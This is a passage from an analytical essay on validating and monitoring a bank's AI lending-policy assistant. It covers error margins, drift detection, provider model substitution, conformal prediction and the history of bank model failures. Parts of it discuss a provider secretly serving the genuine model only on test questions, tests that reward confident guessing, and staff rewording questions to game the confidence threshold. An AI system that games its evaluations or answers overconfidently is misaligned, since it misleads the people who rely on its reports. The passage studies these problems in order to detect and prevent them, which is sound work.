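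This is correct about category C but only partly correct about the whole margin. Category B exists because next year's borrowers may differ from last year's, and the EBA expressly includes cases where borrowers' characteristics fall outside the range in the data. But a bank can add a margin only for a change it has identified. It would have added nothing for the new loan product if it hadn't known about the product.

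The bank can do a little better by assuming the worst. If a share *u* of the released answers are to questions of an untested kind, and the error rate on the tested kinds is at most *e*, then the overall error rate is at most

$$(1-u)\,e + u$$

This treats every answer to an untested question as wrong. With *e* at 3.9% and *u* at 5%, the total is 8.7%, which is within a limit of 10%. With *u* at 10%, it is 13.5%. The bank can therefore tolerate up to about 6% of questions being untested without knowing how the assistant handles them.

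To estimate *u*, someone has to read a random sample of questions and count those outside the approved use, which is much quicker than marking the answers. The estimate is also uncertain, since *u* could be as high as 1.0% even if the reader found no such question among 300. The reader may also miss an untested question that resembles a tested one. So the critic is right that a margin cannot replace a restriction, because the margin covers errors on the approved use and the restriction is needed to keep *u* small.

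### Sending more answers to people

A margin usually means that the software releases fewer answers and sends more to the credit policy team. Reviewers make mistakes too, so if the bank counts every answer they handle as safe, it has only moved the risk from a system it measures to people whose mistakes it doesn't measure.

Suppose a higher threshold sends reviewers 1,000 more answers a month, 60 of them wrong. The reviewers catch 80% of the errors and mistakenly change 1% of the right answers. They miss 12 errors and introduce about 9, so about 21 wrong answers reach the branches instead of 60. On these figures, the review removes most of the risk and moves the rest to the reviewers. It takes 167 hours, or a little over four hours for each error it prevents.

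If the reviewers caught fewer than about 16% of the errors, they would introduce more errors than they removed. Experts should easily catch more than that, but the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues show that other people may not. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. A bank that sent doubtful answers to a branch manager who knew no more about the policy than the loan officer might well get the same result.

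The objection is therefore a good reason to measure how many errors the reviewers catch, which the bank can do by slipping some answers with known errors into their queue. Before raising the threshold, the bank should also check how many hours they have for reviews. A team with time for 500 careful reviews will do 1,000 badly, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. For the other 500 questions, the software could show the officer the relevant policy paragraph without giving an answer.

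## Monitoring after deployment, and models that change

The 300 marked answers behind the lending assistant's margin describe the assistant during the weeks the bank tested it. Afterwards, staff ask different questions, the provider releases new versions and the bank rewrites its policy. A bank uses ongoing monitoring to find out whether such changes have made its test results wrong.

### How a bank monitors a model

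A monitoring plan has a few metrics, a threshold for each, and a response for when a metric crosses its threshold. For a PD model, the obvious metric is the default rate in each grade, but defaults take up to a year to appear. In the meantime, many banks compare current applicants with those in the development data, using the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

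Here *a_i* is the share of current applicants in band *i*, and *e_i* is the share in the development data. If applicants with debt ratios above 40% rise from 10% of the total to 30%, the index is 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates a stable population, and a value above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If defaults run at 1.5 times the predicted rate in every grade, the ranking still works, and the bank can recalibrate by multiplying each PD by 1.5. If the riskiest grade no longer defaults more often than the safest, rescaling won't help and the bank has to redevelop the model. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest considering adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment when performance "deviates meaningfully from expectations". The same applies to the assistant: if answers given with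 0.90 confidence are right only 80% of the time, the bank can correct the confidence figure, but if the AUROC has fallen to 0.5, it needs another way to estimate confidence.

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC examiner framework ties metrics and thresholds to how quickly a system changes and how much its output normally varies. It also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. An assistant with a 3% error rate could still tell every officer who asks about maternity leave to ignore the applicant's income during that leave, which may be unlawful discrimination.

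Under the framework, a bank may also reassess a use after a material change. For the assistant, material changes should include a new model version, a different set of policy documents and any edit to the prompt, since Kim and Kang showed that the preceding text strongly affects a confidence score.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the model or the world that makes earlier test results unreliable. A deployed language model can drift in at least four ways, which differ in who can see them. Some can ruin calibration without changing accuracy.

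New inputs are the easiest change for the bank to see, because it logs what staff ask. In the earlier example, accuracy also fell when calculations rose from a fifth of the questions to half. But if loan officers start pasting in applicants' whole emails, the assistant might still be right 90% of the time while its average confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.96. A monthly report on accuracy would not show this overconfidence.

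Only the provider can directly see a change of version or settings, and sometimes even the provider misses it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents that year in which modified instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A new version can easily have the same accuracy as the old one but different confidence. In *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated its scores, while Opus 5 usually underestimated them.

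The bank can detect changes in the facts by following them. It knows when it rewrites its own policy, but it may be slow to notice that a tax rule has changed. The assistant's confidence will probably stay the same, because the question contains no sign that the old answer is now wrong. Accuracy and calibration therefore normally both get worse. Accuracy stays level only if the new rule happens to make as many old answers right as it makes wrong.

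Users who adapt to the confidence threshold are harder to spot. Suppose the assistant is right on 850 of 1,000 questions. The software releases the 700 answers with confidence above 0.90, of which 35 are wrong, and holds back the other 300, of which 115 are wrong. Officers dislike waiting for the credit policy team, and they discover that wording a question more assertively often lifts the confidence above 0.90. If they get 100 held answers released this way, and those are wrong as often as the rest of the held answers, the number of wrong answers released rises from 35 to 73. The assistant's overall accuracy is still 85%, and the bank will see what the officers are doing only if someone looks for repeated questions in the log.

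### The argument from drift

Critics of validation can combine these changes into a third argument:

1. Validation describes one version of a model under one set of conditions.
2. Versions and conditions change faster than a bank can repeat the validation.
3. So the results expire before the bank can use them.

The first premise is true, and it is also true of PD models. The second depends on how long marking takes and how long a model version, or the conditions around it, lasts. Marking 820 answers takes one expert about 137 hours, or three and a half weeks, so the argument works only if the version or its conditions last less time than that, or not much longer.

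Providers' policies suggest that a fixed version lasts much longer. OpenAI classes a model as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and OpenAI promises to email affected customers. Many of its model names include a date that identifies a fixed version. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a notice that sets December 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5-2025-08-07. That version would have lasted 70 weeks, so one expert could have validated one use of it in the first 5% of that time.

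The same developer asked whether the undated name, gpt-5-mini, would keep working after the dated version closed. This matters because a provider can point an undated name at a newer model, and the bank's software would then keep running on a model the bank had never tested.

The notice periods also leave time for a new validation in most cases. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a notice on June 2, 2026 for image models due to close on December 1, six months later. An email quoted in *Deprecation notice* gave three to six months for a set of older models. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an unofficial guide, puts the minimum at three months for specialised variants and two weeks for previews, or less if there is a safety problem. One expert could mark 820 answers for each of three uses in three months, but marking that many for a single use in two weeks would take two experts working nearly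 full time.

The second premise is therefore false for a fixed version itself. It is close to true for a preview, and it could become true on any day for an undated name. A bank can avoid previews and undated names by choosing a dated version, though it will eventually have to replace that version. The bank can record the version's shutdown date in its model inventory as the latest date on which the validation expires.

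### Changes that nobody announces

All this assumes that a fixed version stays fixed. Doubts about that go back at least to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of ChatGPT's models. In the first draft of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from favouring "yes" to favouring "no" would seem to have lost the ability. When Chen and his co-authors added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the criticism explained much of the original drop but not all of it. Chauvin and colleagues add that the study compared openly different versions, so it wasn't evidence of secret changes.

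In one study, researchers monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model on one provider's service) from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Most remain unconfirmed. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

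Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open models, which many companies host, and none affected the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. That is reassuring for a bank that buys directly from OpenAI, but those endpoints were observed for only 6.9 years in total. If the true rate were 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Two of the changes were on Microsoft's Azure, including one to GPT-4o, so an OpenAI model may be less stable when a bank buys it through another company.

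A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. The researchers set the temperature to its minimum, where a model normally gives the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the output alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. The researchers looked for five such prompts on each endpoint and sampled each prompt three times a day. If the two tokens are still equally likely, the three samples for one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts on the same day only about once in 1,000 days.

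Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public log, having redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, so cost should not deter a bank that can use the method.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and use the genuine model for those. Substitution is harder to detect because honest providers also use different temperatures and default instructions without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes a substitute model from a change in settings by calculating how improbable each reply is under a local copy of the advertised model. A different setting shifts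 the probabilities of the whole batch, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stay improbable after adjusting for that shift.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on endpoints with no substitution. Under the same calibration, adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had no power to detect a 10% substitution. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one case that a bank should care about, when the substitute was an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings.

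These methods are least useful for the models a bank is most likely to buy. Providers of the strongest closed models generally withhold token probabilities, some fix the temperature, and nobody outside the provider has a copy of the model to compare against. A positive result is only a warning, because the token-probability method can detect a single step of further training, which might not affect the assistant's calibration at all, and it can't tell a change of model from a change of hardware.

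### Comparing answers over time

A bank can still use the method of Garcia-Lorite and Merino by saving the assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions and asking the same questions again later. Suppose that at launch the assistant answers "yes" to the question about rental income in 90 of 100 runs and "no" in 10. Three months later, it answers "yes" in 78 runs and "no" in 22. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is 0.12.

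Chance alone could produce some of that. If nothing has changed and the true share of "no" is 16%, the average of the two results, then the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84}{100}} \approx 0.052$$

A gap of 0.12 is 2.3 standard deviations, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for one question, but if the bank tracks 20 questions, at least one will move that far by chance about a third of the time. With 400 runs on each side, the same gap would be 4.6 standard deviations and leave little doubt. The bank therefore needs to save plenty of runs at launch, because it can't collect more once the provider has shut the version down.

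The formula works for questions with two possible answers. For questions with many, Garcia-Lorite and Merino draw 1,000 random resamples from 300 saved runs to see how far the distance varies by chance. It varied more for a question that produced 11 different answers than for one that produced two, and they conclude that no single sample size suits every question. They also allow each period to be compared with either the previous period or the launch. Comparing with the launch is safer, because a drift of two points a month would not stand out from month to month but would reach 24 points in a year.

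The bank can track stated confidence in the same way, on both the fixed questions and live ones, to help find the cause of a change. If confidence rises on the fixed questions, the model or the bank's own prompt has probably changed. If it rises only on live questions, staff are probably asking different things or wording them differently. If the facts change, confidence may stay the same on both sets, and the bank will find out only by marking answers.

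### Conformal prediction

Another method uses marked answers to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, without requiring calibrated confidence. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works best when the possible answers form a short list, so suppose the bank uses its assistant to grade applicants as low, medium or high risk under fixed rules, and the assistant states a confidence for each grade. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

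1. The bank takes 99 past applications for which experts have established the correct grade, and which nobody used to adjust the assistant.
2. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the confidence the assistant gave to the correct grade. A high score means that the assistant did badly.
3. It chooses an error target *α*, say 10%, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10), which is the 90th.
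4. For a new application, it keeps every grade whose score is at or below the cutoff.

If the 90th score is 0.75, the bank keeps every grade with a confidence of at least 0.25. An applicant with 0.05 for low, 0.65 for medium and 0.30 for high gets the set "medium or high", so the bank sends the case to a person. An applicant with 0.90 for medium gets a single grade, which the software can use.

If the new application is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked, so it will be among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the assistant is badly overconfident. Poor confidence estimates only make the sets larger, so more cases go to people.

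But the 90% is an average over all applications, and the bank acts without review only on single grades. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, 700 get a single grade, of which 95 are wrong, and 300 get a larger set, of which 5 miss the correct grade. The overall error rate is 10%, which meets the guarantee, but 13.6% of the unreviewed grades are wrong. For a release rule like the assistant's, an upper bound on errors among released answers is more relevant.

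The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the old ones would be equally likely to arrive in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If a new version of the model spreads its confidence differently, the cutoff of 0.75 might capture the correct grade only 82% of the time, and the method would not detect the drop.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that adapts. After each case whose correct answer becomes known, it changes the error target:

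$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *γ* controls how quickly the working target changes. With *α* at 0.10 and *γ* at 0.02, a miss lowers the working target from 0.100 to 0.082, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it by 0.002, so one miss in every ten cases leaves the target unchanged.

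The error rate eventually approaches 10% regardless of drift, but this can take a long time. For these settings, the worst-case gap between the actual error rate and the target after *T* marked cases is 0.92/(0.02*T*). If the bank marks 250 cases a month, that gap is 18 percentage points after one month and 1.5 points after a year. The method can also make too many errors for weeks and then compensate with sets so large that they are useless, which does not help the applicants it has already graded wrongly.

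The need for marked answers is the main practical difference between all these methods:

| Method | Marked answers it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking token probabilities or near-tied prompts | None | Whether a change affects calibration |
| Comparing answers to fixed questions | None | Changes in the facts, new kinds of question |
| Tracking the types of live question | None, but someone has to sort them | Changes in the model |
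| Back-testing released answers | A random sample each period | Small or very recent changes |
| Split conformal prediction | One set at the start | Any drift after that |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | A steady supply | Short periods with many errors |

A sensible bank would continuously run the comparisons that take little work, and mark more answers when one sets off an alarm. It would still need to mark a random sample of answers regularly, since a change in the facts may not set off an alarm.

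### Whether monitoring should replace validation

If models change this much, monitoring might deserve most of the effort that banks now put into validation. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, a white paper from his own firm, Breeden (2025) argues that continuous monitoring should become the main control for language models. He calls a test on one date "necessary but insufficient" because a model that passes may behave differently weeks later, or on its first day if customers ask something unexpected. In an opinion piece, *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, Breeden (2025) adds that banks' model risk teams have historically focused almost entirely on validation and done little monitoring.

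He mistakenly writes that language models "continuously learn and adapt from new data", and argues that this makes back-testing less informative. A fixed version doesn't learn from the questions it answers. Its replies vary with the text it receives, but its parameters stay the same until the provider changes them. His argument is stronger when it relies on unexpected questions, which validation can't cover even if the model doesn't change.

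Breeden also doubts that people can do the monitoring, and he cites three findings from psychology. Studies of air traffic control and industrial inspection have found that attention declines during long periods of watching for rare events. People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, as researchers observed in airport baggage screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. People also come to trust automated systems that are usually right, including medical software and driver assistance.

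These tasks are all quite different from checking an answer about lending policy, where the reviewer can look up the rule. The evidence also applies less to the answers held back for review. In the earlier example, 40% of those were wrong, so the credit policy team would expect errors. Markers are more likely to miss errors in released answers, where they are rare. If the assistant's true error rate is 10%, a sample of 250 will contain about 25 errors. Markers who miss three in ten will report 17 or 18, at the edge of the green zone, and the bank may conclude that nothing is wrong. Planting answers with known errors in the sample would show how many the markers miss.

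Breeden proposes having a second language model check the first and pass only doubtful messages to people. He accepts that the two models may share biases but blames vague instructions. He recommends that staff list specific statements that must be true of any compliant message and have the second model check each one, instead of asking it whether the message is ethical. This is good advice for rules the bank can write down, such as which loan terms a message must state correctly. It helps less when both models misread the same clause, and the opinion piece gives no figures for how many errors get through. A bank that used this filter would still need to have staff check some of the messages the second model approved.

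The main reason to validate first is to find errors before any loan depends on the assistant's answers. Suppose the bank launches the assistant without validation, releases 10,000 answers a month and marks 250 of them. If the true error rate is 7% instead of the 5% that its confidence implies, each month's sample has only about a 49% chance of leaving the green zone. The bank would need two months on average to notice, and by then it would have given out 1,400 wrong answers, 400 more than it expected. Marking 820 answers in a trial before launch would have given the bank an 80% chance of catching the problem.

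Monitoring also depends on test results from launch, which give the bank saved answers for comparison and a basis for its thresholds. Garcia-Lorite and Merino add that testing before launch reduces uncertainty about the behaviour that a bank can foresee. Breeden calls validation before deployment "a critical step", so he disagrees with them mainly about where additional work should go. He is probably right to favour monitoring for a system whose questions are hard to predict. But the assistant has a narrow use and a fixed version, and skimping on its first validation would save only three and a half weeks on a system the bank might run for more than a year.

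Drift is therefore not a reason to skip validation, but it does mean that each result needs an expiry condition. The bank can set some of these conditions in advance by requiring new marking whenever the version, prompt or policy changes. For changes it can't foresee, it has to rely on the comparisons and the monthly sample, and accept that it will find some late.

Breeden warns that managers who find a fault in a system will keep it running if they have nothing to replace it with. He wants banks to decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown and to keep a fallback ready. For the assistant, the fallback could be a search tool that displays the relevant policy paragraph. He also recommends running an alternative model on a small share of the work, so that the bank knows how well the model performs before needing it. The bank can do this when a provider announces that it will retire a version.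 With three months' warning, the bank can give the replacement version a sample of live questions, mark 820 of its answers and choose a new threshold before the old version shuts down. If the replacement fails the test, the bank will need the search tool on the shutdown date, because it can't get the old version back.

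## Independent challenge and its record in banks

A decision that a replacement version has failed its test will disappoint the people who want to launch it. Bank supervisors want that decision to involve people who can resist pressure from them, which is the purpose of effective challenge.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set out criteria of incentives, competence and influence for validators in 2011. They wanted validators who generally had no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed, who knew enough to find its weaknesses, and whose findings led to changes. The 2026 criteria are expertise, independence, and the standing and influence "to effect any change". The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. They still list misaligned incentives between developers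 and validators as a conflict to manage, so a bank can't take the new wording as permission for developers to approve their own work.

Effective challenge differs from both testing and audit. The lending assistant's developers are testing it when they mark 820 of its answers, perhaps with help from loan officers. Under the 2011 guidance, this testing can count towards validation if an independent party reviews it critically and does further work. The challenger asks whether the 820 questions resemble those staff ask and whether a threshold of 0.90 is strict enough, and can delay the launch if not satisfied. Internal auditors check that the challenge took place, that it was rigorous and that the bank followed its own policies, but they don't repeat the marking.

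Borrowing these practices for language models makes sense only if they work for banks' own models, and the record there is mixed.

### Trading models from 1998 to the financial crisis

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared six large US banks' daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates with their trading results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceptions (losses above the VaR) over the 3,640 days in the combined data, while accurate models would have produced about 36. Fourteen of the 16 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. That was almost four times as many as accurate models would have produced in those three months. In the rest of the period the banks had two exceptions, when accurate models would have produced about 33.

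Five of the six banks had three exceptions or fewer in total, so they would have stayed in the green zone of the Basel back-test. Yet at four of the six, the average VaR was 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was meant to estimate. In his *Comments* on the paper (2001), Simone Manganelli of the European Central Bank answered "very inaccurate!" to the question in its title.

For each bank, Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a competing GARCH model, which predicts the size of tomorrow's swings from the size of recent ones. It used only the bank's past daily profits and losses, with no information about current holdings. At five of the six banks, the GARCH model's average VaR was lower than that of the bank's own model, but its exceptions were comparable in total size. This is an awkward result for the banks, whose own models covered tens of thousands of positions. The comparison somewhat favored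 the GARCH model, because its early forecasts used data from the same days it was forecasting. Its exceptions were also clustered, with 20 of the 43 falling in the same three months of 1998.

The banks did much the same in the next crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007 there were almost no exceptions. Afterwards, the exception rate was between 2.7% and 4% at three banks and between 5% and 10% at the other two. A rate of 10% means 25 exceptions in 250 days, and ten are enough for the red zone. Over the whole period, though, the rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, because the low rate before June 2007 offset the high rate afterwards.

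Most of this failure came from the banks' method. They estimated risk from an average of about three years of market history, so a few weeks of turmoil barely changed the estimate. Supervisors made the problem worse by requiring at least a year of history. The banks' estimates still predicted the size of the next day's profit or loss better than the rivals' estimates did. In the terms used for confidence estimates, the banks' estimates had some discrimination but poor calibration.

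### JPMorgan's losses in 2012

JPMorgan lost more than $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Early that year, the office that held them had adopted a new VaR model, which halved the calculated risk overnight. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described how the model worked in practice. According to the passages in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the model's developer also operated it, parts of it were untested, and someone had to upload trading data by hand every day. The OCC later called the implementation "shocking".

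Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that JPMorgan's own investigators found a spreadsheet formula error that lowered the new model's VaR. Ordinary checking should have caught it. In Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), a former head of market risk at the bank said that new models usually ran alongside the old ones for about three months before the bank relied on them. If the bank had done that here, reviewers would have had three months to ask why the new model's VaR was half the old one's.

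The bank had a second risk model and two independent reviews of its traders' valuations, but still had no effective challenge. The second model had estimated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, which proved about right. According to a case study by the Yale Program on Financial Stability, a valuation control group and the bank's controller each reviewed the valuations, and neither objected. The bank later decided that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith, and cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

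By April 2013, JPMorgan was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013). That many changes would make any back-test hard to interpret, since no single model would have a long record.

### Default estimates at German banks

The best evidence on incentives comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). From 2007, large German banks could use their own estimates of the probability of default (PD) to calculate how much capital they needed. They switched one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years a bank's PDs determined its capital for some loans but not for others.

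Two banks that lend to the same firm in the same year should estimate similar probabilities of default (PDs) for it. Behn and colleagues found that PDs were 22% to 29% lower when the bank's capital depended on them. If a bank whose capital didn't depend on the estimate put the firm's PD at 2%, a bank whose capital did would typically put it between 1.4% and 1.6%. Interest rates on the loans with the lower PDs were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks understood the risk and left it out of the PD. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

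The gap was largest where a bank had most to gain from it, such as at banks short of capital. But the banks don't seem to have simply marked down their old estimates, because PDs on existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio switched. The problem was worse for new loans. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They accept that other explanations are possible, though the comparison within firms rules out many of them.

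Supervisors had approved all these models. They would have struggled to prove that any one PD was too low, because telling a true default rate of 2% from an estimate of 1.5% takes about 4,000 borrowers, by the sample-size formula used for the assistant. Traders' losses appear daily, and too many of them raise a bank's capital requirement within a year. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest that this gave banks a reason to set VaR too high. This difference in how easily errors are detected may be why incentives pushed trading models towards caution and credit models towards optimism.

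### Judging guidance by its failures

A defender of the 2011 guidance could fairly object that little of this evidence is about the guidance. The trading data come from before 2011, and the German banks were never subject to it. Only the JPMorgan losses came afterwards, and that bank plainly didn't follow the guidance. Successful challenges are also harder to see, because when a validator rejects a bad model, there is no loss for the bank to report or the Senate to investigate.

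For this reason, famous disasters don't show that validation is useless. But the same reasoning could defend a worthless rule, so it isn't evidence that validation works either. Testing that would require comparing banks that followed the guidance with similar banks that didn't. The FDIC adopted the text six years after the Federal Reserve and the OCC, so a researcher could compare model losses at the banks it supervises with those at similar banks, before and after 2017. None of the studies above does this. When the agencies replaced the guidance, they cited fifteen years of "supervisory experience and industry feedback" and gave no estimate of the losses it had prevented.

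The studies support one of the practices, outcomes analysis. Berkowitz and O'Brien, O'Brien and Szerszen, and Behn and colleagues had no stake in the models, and all found the faults by comparing estimates with outcomes. So the method works when independent people have the data. It is much less clear that banks reliably apply it to their own models or act on what they find.

### What test scores reward

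Companies that make language models also have an incentive problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 questions out of 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to those 30, but an average of 76 if it guesses, with no penalty for the 24 it gets wrong on average.

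A penalty for errors changes this. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the grader wants before the model answers. Answering is better than abstaining when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

$$p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

For *t* = 0.90, the penalty is 9 points. The guessing model would score 76 − 24 × 9 = −140, while the abstaining model would still score 70.

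The formula also implies that a bank that releases answers only above 0.90 confidence is treating a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a right answer is good. An ordinary test has no penalty for wrong answers. Even the net score that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, has a penalty of only 1, so it rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model could therefore do well on either kind of test and still answer far too readily for this bank.

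Human graders may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, so developers who train a model on those ratings reward confidence. The parallel with German banks is fairly close, since in both cases the people who produce the estimate benefit when it errs in one direction, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

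Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, because adding new tests for false statements would leave the old incentive in place. This seems right but incomplete. Penalizing wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile, but it can't help a model that has no signal of which answers are wrong. An answer or abstention also shows only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold *t*. Developers need a proper scoring rule to reward accurate confidence estimates at every level.

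A bank can't rescore the leaderboards, but it can use the penalty in its own tests. In the first example of 200 marked answers, the software released 100, of which 80 were right and 20 wrong. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the software scores −100, so by the bank's own standard, releasing nothing would have been better. The later sample of 250, with 22 errors, scores +30.

The bank should also consider which of its staff benefit from high confidence. If managers judge the project team by how many expert hours the assistant saves, the team benefits from every answer the assistant releases. Without falsifying anything, the team could try six prompts and keep the one that produces the most answers above 0.90. Judging the team by the penalised score would reduce this temptation, as would giving someone outside the team control of the threshold.

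### What a bank can make a provider change

A validator who finds a fault in the bank's own PD model can insist that the developers fix it. If she finds that a provider's language model is overconfident about rental income, she can only report it. She can't change the model's training, parameters or retirement date. On a strict reading of the 2026 definition, nobody at the bank can effectively challenge the language model, because nobody there can "effect any change" in it.

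The validator can still challenge the application, where the bank controls the prompt, the documents, the threshold, the permitted questions and whether the assistant runs at all. The 2011 guidance lists steps for managing a model's limitations, including adjusting its output, restricting its use and relying on other models. A bank can take all of these steps without the provider's agreement. The loss of influence therefore matters less than it first appears, as long as she has the authority to switch the assistant off and the bank can work without it.

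A bank has the most influence over a provider before it signs a contract. It could ask for fixed versions, notice of changes and permission to publish its test results. But a contract can't make the model's confidence estimates accurate, and a small bank may have to accept the standard terms.

After that, the bank's influence over the provider comes mainly from its ability to switch to another. If the bank uses the assistant for three purposes, validating a rival provider's model on 820 answers for each purpose would take about 410 hours. A large bank can spare that time, but a threat to switch is credible only if someone has already done much of the work. Several banks that shared their findings might get a provider's attention when one bank alone would not, particularly if they could show the same error in the same kind of question.

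### Outside evaluators and rival models

Few people at a bank have all the knowledge this kind of challenge needs. Model validators understand back-tests and default data, and the credit policy team knows whether an answer about rental income is right, but neither group is likely to know much about how post-training affects stated confidence. The bank can combine the two groups or hire an outside evaluator, since the 2026 guidance accepts outside parties as validators of vendor products if the bank oversees the work. The 2011 guidance called for a written scope. For the assistant, the scope might specify the model version, a random sample of released answers and a rule for disputed ones, all agreed before anyone sees the results.

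It is easier to hire an outside evaluator with the right expertise than one with the right incentives. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to please whoever pays, so the bank should treat a good result with some suspicion if the model's provider paid for it. One evaluator could serve many banks cheaply, mostly by reusing methods and questions about common rules, but each bank would still have to test its own prompt and documents.

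A rival model can also act as a challenger, and the GARCH results suggest that it can be very simple. For the assistant, such a model would predict the error rate for each type of question from recent marked answers, without using the language model's stated confidence. Suppose the bank updates this prediction monthly, with a weight of 0.8 on the old prediction and 0.2 on the new month's error rate. The predicted rate for rental questions is 4% when the policy changes, and the assistant starts getting 30% of them wrong while its stated confidence stays at 0.95. The prediction rises to 9.2% after one month and 13.4% after two. A bank with a 10% limit would stop releasing these answers after the second month.

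Giving the latest month more weight would make the prediction adjust faster but also make it less stable. If the bank marks only 20 rental questions a month, a single extra error moves that month's rate by five percentage points. O'Brien and Szerszen saw the same trade-off in the crisis, when the GARCH models adjusted faster than the banks' own models but moved too much after large one-day losses. The simple prediction is therefore better used to question the assistant's confidence than to replace it. If the two diverge for two months in a row, the project team should have to explain why.

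Unlike the simple rival, a second language model can challenge individual answers. Suppose the assistant gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. The second model gives the same wrong answer to 30 of them and the right answer to the other 20, but it also gets 20 wrong that the assistant got right. If the bank sends every disagreement to an expert, she reviews 40 answers and catches 20 errors. That is an efficient use of her time, but 30 errors remain among the 960 answers on which the models agree, and staff may trust those answers more because the models agree.

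### Bank examination as a template

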